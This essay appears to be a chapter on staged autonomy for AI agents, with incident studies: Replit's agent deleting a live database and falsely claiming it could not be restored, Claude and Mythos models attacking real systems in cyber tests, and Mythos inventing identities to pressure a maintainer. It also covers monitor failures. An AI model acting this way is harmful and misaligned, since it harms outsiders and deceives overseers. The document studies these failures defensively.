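An agent that performs well under supervision may do worse without it, even if the developer judged it by what it proposed before any corrections. For example, thieves have little reason to study a refund agent while a clerk approves every payment, but they may start once they learn that small refunds go out automatically. The model may also behave differently if its instructions reveal whether someone will check its work, so developers should keep those instructions identical before and after raising its autonomy.

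Commercial pressure favors raising an agent's autonomy, because doing so saves money immediately, while lowering it again requires staff whom the company may have reassigned or dismissed. Developers can also adjust the system to pass the test for the next stage. In Doctronic's pilot, the AI referred 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but it would change the system during its test, and only toward greater autonomy. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

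Autonomy levels sometimes go down. Besides tightening Doctronic's promotion rule, Utah removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from its list. In this case and Cruise's, a regulator had the power to impose the restriction. Two cases are too few to show how often companies restrict their own agents, but they suggest that someone outside the project should have the power to withdraw a permission.

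The person who produces the evidence shouldn't also judge it. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its AI, and Utah responded by starting an independent review. The state also audits companies during their pilots and verifies the key figures in their monthly reports. A small retailer can get a similar check by having an employee who didn't build the agent decide which refunds were wrong.

### A promotion plan for the refund agent

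The plan below is illustrative. It covers refund requests for domestic orders, with the current model, instructions and tools.

| Stage | What runs without approval | Needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Shadow, one month | Nothing; staff settle all 2,000 requests, and the agent records what it would have done | No more than 29 wrong decisions by the agent |
| 2: Credits, one month | Store credits of up to $20 | The bookkeeper finds at least 18 of 20 planted errors, and nothing triggers a withdrawal |
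| 3: Small refunds, two months | Refunds of up to $50 to the original card as well | Nothing triggers a withdrawal |
| 4: Full grant | Refunds of up to $200 to the original card as well | No further promotion planned |

At every stage, a clerk approves larger refunds and the 200 unusual emails, and the agent has no means of paying a different account.

Suppose the retailer's staff get 2% of requests wrong. An agent with the same error rate would make about 40 errors in a month and have less than a 5% chance of passing the first threshold. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 98% chance. When the agent and the staff disagree, another employee chooses the right answer without knowing which one came from the agent. The retailer pays its usual $10,000 in wages for the month, plus the cost of running the agent.

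Stage 3 relies on the bookkeeper instead of the clerk, so the retailer first tests the bookkeeper by planting errors in the refund list. These are fake entries, and no money moves. Someone who recognized only 70% of errors would have about a 4% chance of finding 18.

**Withdrawal.** The agent goes back to needing approval for everything if any of these events occurs:

- It discloses another customer's data.
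- Money reaches an account other than the original card.
- Its refunds reach the $5,000 daily limit.
- The bookkeeper finds nine or more wrong refunds in a five-day check.

At Stage 4, an agent with a 1% error rate would trigger the last rule by chance less than once every two years. If its error rate rose to 5%, a single check would almost certainly detect the increase.

The clerk or bookkeeper can withdraw a permission immediately, but only a finance manager who isn't responsible for the agent's savings target can grant or restore one. Approving every request again would take a clerk a little over two hours a day, so the retailer keeps that much time available.

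The retailer uses the 2,000 requests from the shadow month as a test set. After any change to the model, instructions or tools, the agent handles them again with payment disabled and must meet the original threshold. It then spends a week at the previous stage. Each month, the retailer replaces some of the requests with newly audited ones so that nobody can tune the agent to a fixed set of answers.

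## Finding out why a grant of autonomy failed

Taking a permission away from an agent limits further harm but doesn't explain what went wrong. If the refund agent in the illustrative example emailed one customer's address to another, the retailer might blame "an AI mistake" and reword the agent's instructions. Rewording them would do little to prevent a repeat if the cause was a credential that gave the agent access to every customer's orders.

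It helps to treat an incident as a test of the argument for the agent's autonomy. An investigator asks what the developer permitted, which premise made that seem safe, and whether the premise was false. They also ask how the problem came to light and what has changed since.

### Replit's unenforced code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a company for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

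According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database during development sessions. The freeze was just an instruction, so it protected the data only if the agent obeyed it.

Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters that failed to stop unauthorized changes. Removing an agent's access is a much better safeguard than repeating a warning it has ignored.

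The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded, but he could have lost the data by believing the agent. The agent also said that it had "panicked", which reveals little about why it deleted the data. An agent's account of its own failure is more text from the same model, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the database could be restored.

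Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that Replit had started separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". The company also improved its restore tools and began work on a mode that limits the agent to planning and chatting. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

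These changes replace an instruction with a technical limit, so an agent that ignores a freeze can no longer delete live data by the same route. It can still write faulty code that damages live data once someone publishes it, so the application needs testing.

### OpenClaw's lost approval rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. According to her posts on X, she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This arrangement had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

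Her real inbox was much larger. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a long task fills the context, the software replaces earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue reported that her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

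Her justification relied on two false premises: that the test inbox resembled the real one, and that the approval rule would last for the whole task. More testing on the small inbox wouldn't have exposed either, because that inbox never held enough mail to trigger compaction.

Saving the rule in a file that the agent rereads would make it harder to lose, but the agent could still fail to follow it. A stronger correction is to give the agent a credential that can't delete mail, or to have the mail software hold each deletion until the user confirms it. The user could then retest the agent on a full-size copy of the inbox.

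### Anthropic's test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if the models couldn't reach real systems.

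The instructions told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment. The consequences differed by model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter more of that company's systems.
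- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

#### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

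The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. The harmful action had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic keeps detailed logs and knows how to search them.

#### The revised explanation

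In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they often repeated this in their written reasoning. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, restarted in the same way, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also wrote that it shouldn't have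 made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

Both explanations are partly right. Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the false belief about the environment was a decisive cause. But anyone who relied on the models to stop if the isolation failed was also mistaken, and repairing the network doesn't correct that mistake.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded monitoring, set requirements for outside partners and added tests that have no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

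Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have worked. Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The monitor's failure supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the automatic reviewer, although the reviewer would have missed one incident too.

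### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but with a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, both so they could download tools and to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

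In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces 17 of them to nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

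AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The team found it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch these tests as they ran.

Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits. But in other runs, agents exceeded the limits even though they had what they needed to succeed.

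#### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer it targeted was a real person. They resumed the task just before the model submitted its malicious code, using software to simulate the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They edited the compaction summary of the model's earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

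The additions made Mythos 5 more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue working, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

An explicit instruction not to attack made much more difference, reducing attacks to 3 in 25 (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%). The instruction was in the summary, and a model might follow it more reliably if it came from the user. But a developer couldn't safely let an agent keep dangerous access while relying on an instruction that fails this often.

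The replay also shows why interviewing an agent is a poor way to test it. If a developer had asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer was acceptable, it could have said no and then attacked. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

#### Why an agent held back

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

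A low rate can have several causes. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of zero may partly reflect limited ability. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles. The newest Claude models usually cited the harm or the limits of the task, which is more reassuring, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

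UK AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires a reason for granting internet access. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### What users report

These incidents come from unusual settings or prominent users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for more ordinary failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to identify 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user didn't expect. Some posts described several problems, so they counted 6,623 reported failures.

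| Reported failure | Number | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Working on and on without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Exceeding the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |

Agents exceeded their scope in 7.5% of the failures the researchers found, not in 7.5% of all tasks. To calculate a failure rate, one would need to know how many tasks these users had delegated, including those that went well.

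Suppose the illustrative retailer receives 40 complaints about its refund agent, and three of them (7.5%) concern actions beyond the agent's authority. That share is the same whether the agent handled 2,000 requests or 200,000, but the rate of such complaints would be one per 667 requests in the first case and one per 66,667 in the second.

The shares don't even show which failures are most common. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about specific kinds of failure, the number who had experienced each kind was almost uncorrelated with its rank on Reddit. People probably don't post about every needless question, so the figures don't establish that agents act without asking more often than they ask unnecessarily.

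The survey also found that users expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. As a long-term fix, they most often proposed rewording the agent's instructions, but they favored changing its permissions when the failure concerned autonomy. Rewording takes little effort and may be enough for minor annoyances, but Lemkin's experience shows that it can be inadequate when an agent is able to delete live data.

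### What incidents can't show

One incident can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but collecting incidents doesn't show how often it happens. People rarely announce that an agent cleaned up their inbox correctly or report near misses, such as a deletion that failed because a password had expired. The Replit and OpenClaw cases became widely known partly because the people affected had large audiences.

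Even a complete count of harmful runs can mislead. Anthropic's first search found six among 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, while AISI found nine among Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The models differed, and Anthropic's total probably includes many runs that gave the model little opportunity or reason to attack a real system. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Neither rate predicts how often a refund agent or a coding assistant will cause harm, particularly because both organizations had told the models to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards.

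Developers can partly fill this gap by logging every action that a reviewer blocks, every draft that a clerk rejects and every mistake that staff undo in time, along with the total number of actions. These near misses are far more common than disasters, and they show which safeguard stopped the harm.

### Matching the correction to the false premise

The table lists each false premise with a sign that might have exposed it sooner and a correction. The signs are easier to see in hindsight, and many agents that ignore a minor instruction never delete a database. A sign is therefore a reason to check the premise, but it doesn't prove the premise false.

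| False premise | Case | Early sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent will obey an instruction | Replit | It ignores a minor instruction, or needs the same one twice | Reduce its access and enforce the limit in software |
| The approval rule will last for the whole task | OpenClaw | It stops asking partway through a long task | Restore approval, enforced by software outside the agent |
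| A small test represents the real work | OpenClaw | Live tasks are larger than any in the test | Restore approval and retest at full size |
| The environment is isolated | Anthropic | The agent gets a response from an outside system | Cut the connection and test the boundary before resuming |
| The model will stop if the harm is real | Anthropic, AISI | It says one thing when asked and does another in a simulation | Reduce its access and retest its behavior |
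| An old risk judgment covers a new model | AISI | The model changes but nobody reviews its permissions | Restore approval or reduce access until a retest |
| Somebody will notice | Anthropic | An outsider or an unrelated search finds the problem first | Reduce access until monitoring catches planted errors |

Reducing the agent's access should usually come first because it works even while the cause is unknown. Requiring approval again helps only if the approver reads the requests, and software that enforces a limit takes time to build.

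The retest should include many simulated replays of the incident, because an agent that stops once may not stop the next time. By the rule of three, after 25 replays without a repeat, the true repeat rate could still be as high as about 12%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 60 replays without a repeat.

The same symptom can have several causes. Suppose the retailer's bookkeeper finds nine wrong refunds in a five-day check, when about three would be normal, and the agent goes back to needing approval for everything. The retailer then looks for what the nine have in common:

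- If all the orders came from one warehouse, its records may be wrong, and a better model wouldn't help.
- If the customers' messages share unusual wording, someone may have found a way to manipulate the agent. The retailer should add a software check that doesn't depend on the message.
- If the agent also fails the saved test requests that it used to pass, an update may have made it worse, and the retailer can go back to the earlier version.

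The bookkeeper may also have missed the previous check, in which case the nine errors built up over ten days instead of five. About six errors would be normal over ten days, and nine could easily be chance. The agent may then be no worse than before, and the retailer should first arrange cover for the bookkeeper.
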